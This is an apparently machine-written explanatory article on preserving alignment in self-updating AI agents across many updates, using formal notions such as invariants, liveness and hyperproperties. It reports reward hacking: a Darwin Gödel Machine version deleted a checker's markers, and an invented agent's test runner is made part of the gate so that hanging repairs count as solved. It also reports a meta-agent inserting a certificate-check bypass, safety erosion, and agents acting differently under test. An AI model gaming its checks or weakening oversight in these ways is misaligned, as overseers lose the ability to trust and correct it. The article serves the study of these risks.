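# Alignment of self-modifying agents over sequences of updates

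## Self-updating agents and the terms needed to describe them

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and uses each result to choose the next step. Most agents are the same program after a task as before it. A self-updating agent keeps something from its work that changes how it behaves later, such as a note in a memory file, a new tool or a change to the model's numerical weights. Over time this produces a long series of versions, each made at least partly by the one before.

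Alignment, roughly, means that a system's aims and behaviour match what the people responsible for it intend. Developers usually test for it one version at a time. The results stay informative for as long as that version is in use, but a self-updating agent may replace the tested version the same day.

The agent state is everything about an agent that an update can change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (October 2026), divides it into four parts: the model's parameters, the memory and context, the tools and skills, and the workflow, which includes the routing of work among several agents. An update is one change to this state that persists into later behaviour. Reading a web page leads to an update only if the agent retains something from it, such as a summary in its memory file. A successor is the version of the agent that exists after an update,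 and a trajectory is the sequence of versions.

### Three kinds of self-updating system

The easiest way for an agent to change itself is to keep its model's weights fixed and edit its harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model. A harness is mostly text and ordinary program code, so an agent that can write software can rewrite its own harness.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper of that name, starts from a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new version attempts benchmark tasks and enters the archive if it still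 runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the researchers' selection of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The first agent, using the same underlying model, had solved 20%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test, which a new version can pass without outscoring its parent. Some ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents.

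Other agents change their own weights. In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) calls a loop parametric if it updates only the model, non-parametric if it updates only memory, tools or interface, and mixed if it does both. In one parametric technique, the model answers the same question many times and trains using the majority answer as the correct one, without a human answer key. Weight changes are harder to inspect than changes to a harness. A reviewer can read an altered line of code, but a training step may slightly change billions of weights, and the reviewer has to infer the effect from the model's later behavior.

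Finally, an agent can build a new agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Such a successor might share no code or weights with its builder, so a reviewer would have no list of differences to check. The builder would shape the successor only through its choices of training data, design and objective. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase more broadly, for any system that can revise and reuse the mechanism governing its later updates, even if people still approve the revisions.

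### The update loop

All these systems go round the same cycle. The agent runs, which leaves a trace of what it did. The trace yields feedback, such as test results or a user's correction. A proposer, often the agent itself, turns trace and feedback into candidate updates. A gate then accepts or rejects each candidate; it may be a benchmark threshold, a proof checker, a human reviewer or some combination. If the gate accepts, the system adopts the update and the next round starts from the new state. In symbols:

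A(t+1) = U(A(t), E(t))

Here A(t) is the agent state at step t, and E(t) is the environment, meaning everything outside the agent's state, such as user requests, files, messages and web pages. U is the whole update procedure, from feedback to adoption. If the gate rejects every proposed change, A(t+1) is the same as A(t).

In the formula, U is usually random because language models sample their outputs from a probability distribution, so two runs from the same starting state can diverge at the first update. E(t) depends partly on the agent, because it contains files and messages that earlier versions wrote. An agent can therefore influence its future updates without changing its own state.

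Chen and colleagues distinguish between a utility proxy and an authorisation condition, both of which a gate can use. The utility proxy estimates how useful a candidate is under the current evaluator. The authorisation condition represents the safety evidence and permissions that the system requires before it commits to the change. They point out that meeting this condition shows compliance with the controls in force at step t, but that those controls may omit some of what users need.

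The same gap exists on the utility side, between the measured score, which the gate can compute, and the true score, which is the quality the measured score is meant to represent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues encountered this gap with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a side experiment, they gave the system the task of stopping its agents from inventing tool output, such as logs of tests that no one had run. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the researchers' checker used to recognise invented output. A false acceptance occurs when a gate accepts an update that is in fact harmful or no improvement.

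Systems differ in whether U can itself change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the code an agent uses to edit itself is part of the agent, but the agent cannot change the rules for choosing parents and scoring children. Chen and colleagues also keep the update mechanism's parameters separate from the four parts of the state. Pu and colleagues define their subject by the revision of U. They split each round into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation, and allow a system to apply the same four stages to U.

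One system of this type is Hyperagents, in which a "meta-agent" can modify both the agent that does the tasks and its own improvement procedure. Where that is possible, U is part of A, and the formula needs a subscript:

A(t+1) = U_t(A(t), E(t)), with U_t contained in A(t)

The gate that judges version 500 may then be the work of version 499.

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents by Roesner and Kohno (2026) that illustrates how a bad update can persist after its cause is removed. The benchmark contained poisoned tasks with self-signed security certificates, which a careful program refuses to trust. The meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to bypass certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks that had not been used in their development. They continued to do so after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

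What counts as one step is partly a convention. Jiang counts each training round as one cycle when training proceeds in rounds, but counts each small adjustment of the weights as a cycle when the system gathers fresh experience for every adjustment. A thousand updates can therefore mean a thousand edits to a notes file or one stretch of training. For an agent that builds its successors, a thousand updates would mean a thousand generations of models, more than any laboratory has produced.

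### One coding agent through three updates

In an invented example, a company runs a coding agent that maintains its payment software. The automatic gate tests each candidate version on 100 stored repair tasks and accepts the candidate if it solves at least as many as the current version. A task counts as solved when the repaired program passes its tests. Version 0 solves 61 of the 100 tasks.

Three of the tests contact a payment server that is often slow. The gate waits as long as the server needs, but the agent has a deadline, so it keeps rewriting correct repairs when these tests time out. The agent proposes a memory entry with the names of the three tests and a correct note that a time-out there does not mean the repair is wrong. Version 1 solves 64 tasks, and the gate accepts it.

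In the second update, the agent adds a test runner that it wrote itself. The runner skips the three tests listed in the memory entry and adds any other test that times out twice, so that the agent doesn't have to maintain the list. Version 2 solves 66 tasks in half the time, and the gate accepts this update too.

The third update changes the workflow and therefore U. Each of the gate's checks takes all night because the gate waits for slow tests, so the agent proposes that the gate use the new runner too. The company requires any new gate procedure to replay the last 50 decisions first. The new procedure returns the same 50 verdicts, and version 3 goes into service.

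From then on, a repair that makes the program hang no longer counts as a failure. Its tests time out twice, the runner drops them, and the gate counts the task as solved. If a later version writes more such repairs, its measured score will go up while its true score goes down.

It is hard to say which update was the mistake. The memory entry was accurate. The runner did little damage as long as the gate still ran every test, and the new gate agreed with the old one on every case anyone had compared. This fits a general description by Chen and colleagues, in which information that was legitimate where it arose becomes unsafe when later changes increase its persistence, authority or scope. Here an observation about three tests became a rule for all tests, and then a rule for the gate. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether anyone can repair such an influence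 in later versions and keep it from returning once the agent resumes updating.

### How far current systems update themselves

Harness-editing and self-training loops already run for many rounds without a person in each one, though the published examples come mostly from research settings. People still control approval when the product is a new frontier model. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on that model, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and that people remained involved even where parts of the work were automated. AI agents now write most of the company's production code and fix bugs, but people must still review code changes before submission, according to a passage of the report quoted by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026).

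The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true if AI helps at many points while people remain the bottleneck, but an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a formal assessment.

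In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wrote that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

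The strongest outside evidence of a speed-up concerns Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Zinner (2026) reports in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but were much less confident in that share than in the acceleration itself. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the filing for its stock market listing,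 Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026) argues from the METR findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it.

### From single checks to the whole series

Having a person approve each update does not remove the difficulty in the coding example, because people also review updates one at a time. Each review compares two consecutive versions using whatever test is current. If the test never changes and never errs, this process guarantees only that version 1,000 scores at least as well as version 0 on that test. If the test changes, even that is not guaranteed. For example, if version B beats version A on one test and version C beats version B on another, a reviewer cannot tell from those results whether C is better than A.

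For some properties, checking every update is enough. An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every permitted update preserves, so it still holds after 1,000 updates. It is far from obvious whether alignment is an invariant or can be turned into one. If a gate checks each of 1,000 updates and finds nothing wrong with any of them, it is therefore unclear what this implies about the alignment of version 1,000.

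## Properties of single updates and properties of whole sequences

An invariant survives any number of updates by mathematical induction: if version 0 has a property P and every permitted update preserves it, then version 1 has P, so version 2 has it too, and so on without end. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Start: P holds for A(0).
- Preservation: for every reachable state s, and every update from s to s′ that the update procedure in s permits, if P holds for s then it holds for s′.
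- Conclusion: P holds for A(t) at every step t.

In our invented example, a coding agent maintains a company's payment software. If version 0 has no password for the live customer database, and no permitted update can add one, then we know that no later version has the password, even without testing those versions.

Almost all the difficulty lies in the preservation premise. It covers every state the agent could reach, whatever input it gets from users and web pages, whereas a test covers one update to one version. In the coding example, the company replayed 50 old decisions before it let the agent change the gate. None of the 50 involved a repair that makes the program hang, so the replay missed the one kind of case in which the new gate was wrong. The property "a repair that hangs counts as failed" held through version 2 but not in version 3.

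The premise also refers to the update procedure in s, which may differ from the one people examined at the start. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that safety tests designed for the original updater may not cover the candidates that its successor generates. A proof about version 0's gate is of little use once version 12 has a more lenient one. One remedy is to write the gate into the property: "there is no password, and the gate refuses any update that would add one or weaken this rule". Another is to keep the gate out of the agent's reach. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping approval of changes to an update procedure with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace.

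Nobody can list all the reachable states of an agent that writes its own code, so a proof has to cover a larger set of states that people can describe. This often requires proving a stronger property than the one they care about. Suppose the agent must never email customers, and one permitted update switches on every tool in a certain folder. An induction over updates fails if its only hypothesis is that the agent cannot currently send email, because the folder might contain an email tool that is switched off. The prover has to add that the folder contains no such tool, and show that updates preserve this as well.

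### Small changes that add up

Many checks on updates establish something weaker than preservation. A common one requires each version to be close to the version before. Suppose a gate puts 1,000 fixed questions to every candidate and rejects it if more than 1% of the answers have changed. Each update may then alter ten answers, and 100 updates that each alter a different ten will have altered them all. Closeness is not transitive: if A is close to B and B is close to C, A need not be close to C. If d is the share of answers on which two versions differ, all that follows is

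d(A(0), A(n)) ≤ d(A(0), A(1)) + … + d(A(n−1), A(n)) ≤ n × 1%

and for n = 100 this rules out nothing. Complete change is the worst case. If each update altered a random 1% of the answers, about 37% would still be untouched after 100 updates. The gate would accept either sequence.

Comparing each candidate with version 0 instead of its predecessor solves this problem. "At most 5% of answers differ from version 0" is a property of a single version, so a gate can maintain it as an invariant. But the gate will also reject an update that corrects a fifty-first answer, even if the previous fifty changes were all improvements.

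Risk scores behave the same way. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of an update as the difference in risk between consecutive versions, using the same reference evaluator and test environment throughout. These differences add up, so a gate that allows an increase of half a percentage point per update can let risk rise by 16 points over 32 updates. Jiang cites an increase of about that size in SEAgent, a self-updating agent that operates a computer through its screen, whose rate of unsafe task completion on one benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

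### Updates that interact

Suppose a reviewer checks two updates separately, each on version 0. The first lets the agent store users' notes in its memory, which is harmless because the agent treats stored notes as information. The second makes the agent treat stored notes as instructions, which is harmless because the memory contains only the developers' notes. If both are applied, any user can give the agent standing orders. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store an item from "activation authority", which is permission for that item to influence a later decision. The first update expands what can be stored, and the second expands the activation authority of stored notes.

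The reviewer has shown that P holds for u(A) and for v(A), where u and v are the two updates. Neither result implies that P holds for v(u(A)). To establish the preservation premise, the reviewer would have had to check v on a version that already contained u.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, searched for pairs of updates that are safe separately but unsafe together, among updates that no attacker had designed. They generated updates to memory, prompts, skills and tools with established methods, and put them into one harness around a fixed language model. They ran each pair in four configurations: neither update, each one alone, and both together. They kept only pairs for which the agent was safe in the first three configurations and useful with each update alone. On banking tasks from a benchmark called AgentDojo, 22 of the 157 remaining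 pairs produced unsafe behaviour when combined. On two other benchmarks, the figures were 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though every update and every pair in the set was safe.

The rates range from 1.5% to 18% and depend heavily on the choice of tasks and pairs, so they are weak evidence of how often deployed agents fail this way. They do show that such failures happen with ordinary updates.

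A gate that tests the whole candidate, including all earlier updates, can still miss these cases. When Zhang and colleagues tried a method of this type on the same pairs, 6 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo still got through. Testing exposes an interaction only if some test task uses both updates at once. Otherwise, the interaction first appears when a user's request does so. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. With 100 items each in memory, prompts and tools, there are 1,030,000 combinations of two or three items from different components, and one further item adds 10,200.

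Their own method runs just before the agent acts and checks only the combinations active at that moment. It let 2 of the 22 failures through while checking about a third of the agent's actions. This fits Chen and colleagues' advice to check safety when the agent adopts an update and again when it reuses the result.

### The order of updates

Two agents can receive the same updates in different orders and end up different. Say one update adds a filter that examines each note as the agent saves it, and another imports 5,000 notes from an older system. If the filter comes first, it examines all the imported notes. If the import comes first, the filter examines none of them, because they are already in memory. Both agents now run the same code with different memories. An auditor who has approved a list of updates has therefore not approved every sequence that can be built from it.

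Order probably matters even more for changes to weights. Gong and colleagues cite research in which seemingly harmless fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) weakened a model's earlier safety behaviour. A model that gets safety training before task training may therefore be less safe than one trained in the reverse order.

### Safety and liveness

Some failures appear only across a whole sequence of updates. An agent that never fixes a known fault, for example, may look acceptable at every step. To describe such failures, computer scientists treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A system has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set. Alpern and Schneider (1985) used this definition in *Defining Liveness* to make precise an older distinction between safety and liveness.

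A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, if a trajectory violates the property, then there is a step i such that no continuation of the first i states could satisfy it. An example for a self-updating agent is "no version ever switches off the log of its own actions", or

G (log on)

where G means "always". If version 212 switches the log off, the record up to that point refutes the property for good, and it doesn't help that version 213 switches it back on. The term is a technical one: "the benchmark score never falls below 61" is also a safety property, whether or not a lower score would hurt anybody.

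A finite record can refute a safety property but cannot prove it, since version 1,001 may do what the first 1,000 did not. An auditor can detect a violation only if it appears in the record, which can show whether the log was on but not whether the agent meant to mislead its users.

A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, and it must always remain possible for that to happen, whatever has occurred so far. An example is "every fault that a user reports is eventually corrected":

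G (reported → F corrected)

where F means "eventually". No finite record refutes this. After 1,000 versions without a correction, version 1,001 might still bring one. For people who have to decide whether to leave an agent running, such a promise is too weak. A deadline makes it stronger: "corrected within ten updates" is a safety property, and a record of ten updates can refute it.

The two classes also require different kinds of proof. Alpern and Schneider showed in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986) that the kind of induction described above is enough to prove safety properties. A liveness proof also needs a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. The number of uncorrected faults is one such quantity if each update corrects at least one fault and users report no new ones.

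Alpern and Schneider proved in a 1985 paper that every property of single trajectories combines a safety property with a liveness property. One example is "People approve every update until an independent audit has taken place." Its safety part is that no unapproved update comes before the audit, and its liveness part is that the audit takes place. A company could comply with the safety part for years without ever holding the audit.

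### Cumulative bounds

A cumulative bound limits a total over the whole trajectory. If c(t) is the harm done while version t is in service, and c(t) is never negative, the bound is

c(0) + c(1) + … + c(n) ≤ B for every n

For example, a company may require that its agent's wrong refunds never exceed $10,000 over the agent's lifetime. If each version loses $50, every version stays within a limit of $100 per version, but the 201st pushes the total over $10,000. The lifetime limit is also a safety property, because later versions cannot undo past losses and a finite record is enough to show that the total exceeded the limit. If the company requires only that the total stay finite, without setting a limit, no finite record can show a violation.

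A gate that compares only two consecutive versions cannot enforce a cumulative bound. It also needs a running total, stored where the agent cannot reset it. Once the total is part of the state the gate checks, "the total is at most B" is a property of a single state. Statisticians keep the same kind of running total to limit the overall probability of false acceptances. Gong and colleagues add that evaluators should distinguish totals from rates, because an agent that handles more work will have more incidents at the same level of risk.

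### Whether correction remains possible

The people who oversee an agent may want to know whether they could still correct it, even if they never need to. This is a question about possible futures. Branching-time logic deals with such questions by treating each state as a point from which several paths lead on. The requirement is

AG EF correctable

Here A means "on all paths" and E means "on some path", not the agent state A(t) and the environment E(t). The formula means that from every state the agent can reach, some path leads to a state in which people can correct it. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018), a thesis on constructing programs automatically from specifications, uses the same pattern with "reset" in place of "correctable" and calls it the "resettability property".

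The formula does not require that anyone ever makes a correction. Könighofer (2025) shows the difference with a small system. From its first state, the system can either stay there or move to a state where p holds. It can always reach p, but if it stays in the first state forever, p never holds.

Gordon uses nearly the same system to prove that no formula about single runs can express this sort of possibility. Suppose a second, smaller system has only the first state and can only stay there. Every run of the smaller system is also a run of the larger one, so any condition that holds on all runs of the larger system also holds on all runs of the smaller one. But p is always reachable in the larger system and never reachable in the smaller one.

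Overseers can neither confirm nor refute AG EF correctable from a log of what happened. A company that never uses its off switch could have the same log as one whose agent disabled the switch long ago. A drill gives some evidence. If staff manage to restore version 40 while version 300 is in service, then a path to correction existed at version 300. To cover all reachable states, overseers need an invariant that makes correction possible, such as "a working backup, and the authority to install it, lie outside everything the agent can edit".

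Proving that something is possible tests the mathematical model of a system. Lamport's note on *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998) gives the example of a user pressing the q key to make a q appear on the screen. Everyone knows that a user can do this, so if nobody can press the key in the model, the model is wrong. For self-updating agents, the formula has a further weakness, because it doesn't specify who chooses the path. It would be true even if the only way back began with an update that the agent had to propose, whereas overseers would presumably want a path that they can force. The formula is false if the agent can reach an absorbing set of states in which correction is impossible.

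### Properties that compare several runs

Some requirements concern how a system's possible runs relate to one another. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave these requirements their name. An ordinary property is a set of runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty depends on the whole set of runs it could produce. The paper's leading example is noninterference, a computer security rule that the commands of users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance see. One run is not enough to check this, because one has to know what the low-clearance users would have seen without those commands.

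For a self-updating agent, a natural hyperproperty is that it changes itself in the same way whether or not it sees signs of being tested. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, sets out a logic for such statements, and one of his formulas can be adapted:

∀π ∀π′: (same first version and same tasks in π and π′) → G (same updates in π and π′)

The symbols π and π′ stand for any two runs, which may differ in their signs of testing. Two finite runs are enough to refute the formula if one copy of the agent adopts an update during a test and another copy, with the same tasks but no sign of a test, does not. Clarkson and Schneider use the term "hypersafety" for hyperproperties whose violations can always be shown with a finite set of finite runs.

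Language models sample their outputs at random, so two copies would often differ by chance, and the formula is too strict for them. Comparing averages over many runs is more realistic, but a finite sample can make it very improbable that the averages are equal without ruling it out. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar case, a limit on a computer service's mean response time over all its runs. However slow the runs observed so far, further fast ones could bring the mean below the limit.

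An update that only removes behaviours preserves every property of single runs, but it may not preserve a hyperproperty. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three without regard to the secret. The set of possible outputs is therefore the same whatever the secret is. A narrower version always outputs the secret bit. Each of its outputs was already possible before, but now anyone who sees one knows the secret. Hypersafety properties do survive this kind of narrowing.

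Checking hyperproperties takes more data because, as Finkbeiner notes, a violation generally involves several runs. A deployed agent has only one history, so its overseers can compare runs only if they keep copies of earlier states and restart them under different conditions. Gong and colleagues propose such an experiment to test whether self-updating increases risk. They would start two copies from matched states, let one update itself, freeze the part under study in the other, and compare the two some steps later. Without the frozen copy, a rise in incidents might be due only to harder tasks.

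### An unsolved problem

None of these definitions establishes which properties of a real agent will survive a long series of mixed updates. Gong and colleagues write that it is still unclear which safety properties can stay invariant, or at least decline by no more than a known amount, when memory, weights, tools, permissions and evaluators all change together, and what assumptions would guarantee this. They mention PowerPlay, an early design that kept its solutions to old problems as it learned new ones, but keeping old skills does not ensure that an agent keeps its safety constraints.

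Narrow properties are the most promising candidates for preservation across a sequence of updates. For example, people can state exactly what it means for an agent to have no database password, and can enforce this from outside the agent. Nobody has an equally exact definition of alignment in general, so it is hard even to state the premise that each update preserves it.

Jiang reports that safety has eroded under every type of self-modification researchers have examined, including changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow, though nearly all the evidence comes from text and code. In one case, experience from harmless tasks alone made agents more vulnerable to attack on later high-risk tasks. Some loops are designed to improve safety, but those Jiang describes take their proposals from a teacher fixed in advance, so they offer little guidance on agents that supply their own feedback.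 Jiang considers it an open question whether a loop can preserve a safety property with no human input to its goals, feedback, updates or actions. Autonomy and safety need not conflict if it can, but otherwise the conflict follows from the definition of autonomy and affects every such system.

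## What alignment is measured against when goals and tests also change

To judge whether an update preserves alignment, people need a reference standard, the criterion by which a version counts as aligned. When the agent, its tests and its users can all change, there are at least four candidates:

- the original goals, which the developers gave to version 0
- the previous version's goals
- the current wishes of the people the agent serves
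- an authorised standard, meaning written rules that a named body can revise by a set procedure

Suppose a chain of clinics runs an assistant that answers patients' medical questions. Its developers told version 0 to answer directly whenever the guidelines are clear. Of 100 stored test questions, version 0 answers 90 and refers 10 to a doctor. Each of the next 50 updates turns one answer into a referral, so version 50 answers only 40. The guidelines are clear on all 50 of the changed questions. During these updates, the clinics' medical board decides that doctors should handle all questions about medicines for children, however clear the guidelines are. That decision covers 12 of the 50 changes.

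| Reference standard | Verdict on the 50 changes |
|---|---|
| Original goals | All 50 are wrong, because the guidelines are clear |
| Previous version's goals | None is wrong, if the gate tolerates one changed answer in 100 |
| Patients' current wishes | Acceptable, because most patients in a survey like the referrals |
| Authorised standard | 38 are wrong, and the board's decision justifies the other 12 |

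An agent's behaviour can change without its goals changing. If new guidelines had told parents to see a doctor, version 0's instruction would have led to the 12 referrals, and judging the agent by its original goals would give the same result as judging it by the board's rules.

### Standards that move and standards that stay

The previous version's goals are the weakest of these standards because they change along with the agent. As with the gate that let 1% of answers change at each update, any version that the agent can reach in small steps will pass, whether it refers every question or none. The clinics therefore can't infer from approval how the assistant now behaves. If the agent can rewrite the criterion before the check, even a large change can pass.

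Always measuring alignment against the original goals avoids this, and theorems on goal preservation are usually about whether an agent would keep the goals it started with. But a fixed standard also preserves early mistakes. Version 0's instruction made no exception for children, so by that standard the board's correction counts as a loss of alignment.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a related cost, that of assistants that hold people to an outdated picture of their values. In the model, V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would work best in current social conditions. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. The user's values move a fraction w towards E through experience, and a fraction α towards M through the assistant's influence. If E moves at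 a steady speed v, and one leaves out random exploration and the influence of neighbours, the equations settle at a constant lag:

E − V = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With w, α and λ all at 0.1, users' values are 20 steps behind current conditions, compared with 10 if the assistant had no influence. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly, they are 110 steps behind. If it never revises M, the lag grows without limit. Users may not notice, because in the model their trust depends on how closely the assistant matches their own values, which can be as out of date as the assistant's.

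The model assumes that each set of conditions has a best set of values. Tomašev and colleagues do not present this assumption as an ethical claim, and they accept that resisting social change may sometimes be a moral duty. The result therefore counts against a fixed standard only where people ought to adapt.

Tomašev and colleagues also cite a compromise by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which a person whose values change should weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves. If this were applied to a series of agent versions, whether the agent counted as aligned would depend on the weights. If all versions so far had equal weight, version 0 would count for only 1/51 of the total after 50 updates, and an agent could reduce that share by updating more often. Ben Goertzel's "moderated goal evolution" is another compromise, which lets goals change but only under restraint.

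An authorised standard can change even if the agent isn't free to change it. Pu and colleagues write that revisions of behavioural requirements need authorisation and a check of their effects on safety, alignment and the groups concerned. In the clinics, authorisation separates the 12 legitimate changes from the other 38, although all 50 look alike in the test results. But authorisation doesn't guarantee a good rule. The board might rely on the assistant's own summaries of patient complaints, in which case the assistant would be helping to write its own standard. The board's procedure may also need revision, so the clinics must decide who is allowed to change it.

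### When updates change the evaluator

The tests can also change. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists 318 papers on self-evaluation, 82% of them posted in 2026, and describes a trend towards improving evaluators with the same loops they supervise. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that an agent's measured score can rise while its true score falls, even when the test is fixed. When the test changes too, a higher score may only reflect a change in what the test measures.

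If judge J1 scored version A and judge J2 scored version B, the difference has two parts:

J2(B) − J1(A) = [J2(B) − J2(A)] + [J2(A) − J1(A)]

The first bracket is the change in the agent, as scored by the new judge, and the second is the change in the judge. Suppose the old judge gave A 70 and the new judge gives B 75. If the new judge gives A 78, it rates B three points lower than A. Developers can find this out only if they have kept version A, or at least its outputs.

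Rescoring does not show which judge is right. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of human judgements for that purpose. In its setting, a language model judge scores a product's outputs, and the scores could drop because the product got worse or because the judge changed. Li set aside 200 items that people had already rated and had the current judge rescore one of them for every five new items. The product cannot affect these old items, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed.

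When Li swapped in a more lenient judge model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the product alarm responds only to falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, and on the first dataset the method attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs. But the method needs enough rated items. With 50 items and rarer checks, it wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. Li notes that the human ratings can also go out of date, as any frozen standard can.

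A changing evaluator can be an advantage. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets AI evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score. The evaluator stays the same throughout each period, and a challenger can replace it at the end only by scoring higher on a fixed set of cases with known answers. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. If the system compares evaluators exactly, their quality on the fixed cases rises with every replacement. If its estimates can be wrong by up to η, a replacement can lower quality by at most 2η, but these losses could add up if the system makes new estimates each time.

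On a benchmark of long software tasks, the best agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluators. These results are comparable because program tests determine whether an agent has solved a task. Scientific papers have no such tests, so the system can identify the best paper-writing agent only within each period. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted.

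In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that adapted to the agent it was training also improved on a fixed outside benchmark, from 92.61 to 93.95. The judge gained 4.77 points on hard comparisons and lost 0.74 on easy ones. In both projects, the evidence that the evaluator improved comes from labels that the loop could not change.

Even a judge that accurately scores updates on a system's own data can miss losses under new conditions. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied robot-arm and driving systems that retrain themselves on their own experience. It compared the judge used in the retraining loop with a "sealed" judge whose test cases the system could not see. In 5 of 90 robot-arm generations and 10 of 45 driving generations, the loop's judge reported a gain where the sealed judge found a loss. The paper divides the disagreement into judge error, where the loop's judge misjudges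 its own data, and a transfer gap, where a real gain on that data does not carry over to new conditions.

Both occurred in driving. After the first generation, a judge retrained on its own preferences overstated the gain by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.045 for a judge retrained on true scores. Even a judge with no error on the loop's own data would have kept 8 of 15 policies that did worse in Boston, a city outside the training data. Developers therefore need to test an agent on outside cases as well as use an accurate judge, and they have to decide which new conditions matter.

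### Certifying a change to the rules

AI systems may also propose changes to the written rules. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) presents a procedure for accepting or rejecting such proposals when the rules are temporal specifications, which state what must happen after a given event and how soon. One example rule requires hospital staff to record an intervention within three time units of a low-oxygen alarm in at least 90% of cases.

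The designer first divides the rule into a protected core and an adaptable part. The core might require an intervention after every alarm that the hospital classes as critical. An AI proposer may change the adaptable part and, within limits set by the designer, the deadline and success threshold. A separate program, the governor, rejects any other change. By induction, every later version still requires the intervention after each critical alarm. The governor also evaluates the response to each alarm by the rule in force when the alarm went off, so a later, looser rule cannot excuse a late response.

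The governor then tests the proposed rule on new alarms. It adopts the rule only when a statistical lower bound on the success rate reaches the threshold. This is where protecting the core falls short, because the overall success rate is an average:

p = w × p(critical) + (1 − w) × p(other)

where w is the share of critical alarms. If 5% of alarms are critical and staff miss all of them but respond to every other alarm, the success rate is 95%. The rule still requires an intervention after every critical alarm, and the governor would still find that it meets the 90% threshold. Lanotte calls this "masked core failure". The remedy is a separate lower bound for the critical cases, which must also reach its threshold.

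In 200 simulated runs of this 5% case, a governor that checked only the average adopted the rule every time, and one that checked both rates never did. Lanotte also simulated series of revisions under changing conditions. In 27 of 100 series, the average-only governor adopted a new rule while the success rate on protected cases was below its threshold. This never happened when the governor checked both rates. In a simulated ward, the proposer suggested extending the deadline from three time units to eight. The overall success rate was 95.3%, but on critical alarms it was 60.8%. The proposer, which was not designed to cheat, had learned to predict the average and had no data on success in critical cases.

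The separate check is slow when critical cases are rare. In one of Lanotte's calculations, it needs 928 critical cases without a failure, which means about 92,800 cases overall if 1% are critical. It can also fail to approve good rules: one with a true success rate of 92% on critical cases never passed during the simulation. The certificate covers the cases seen during the test, so it applies to later ones only if conditions stay similar. The designer has to choose the core correctly at the start because the procedure never revises it.

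The clinics' patient survey could hide a failure in the same way. It averages over all patients, and the few who urgently needed a direct answer hardly affect the result.

### When the agent changes the people who judge it

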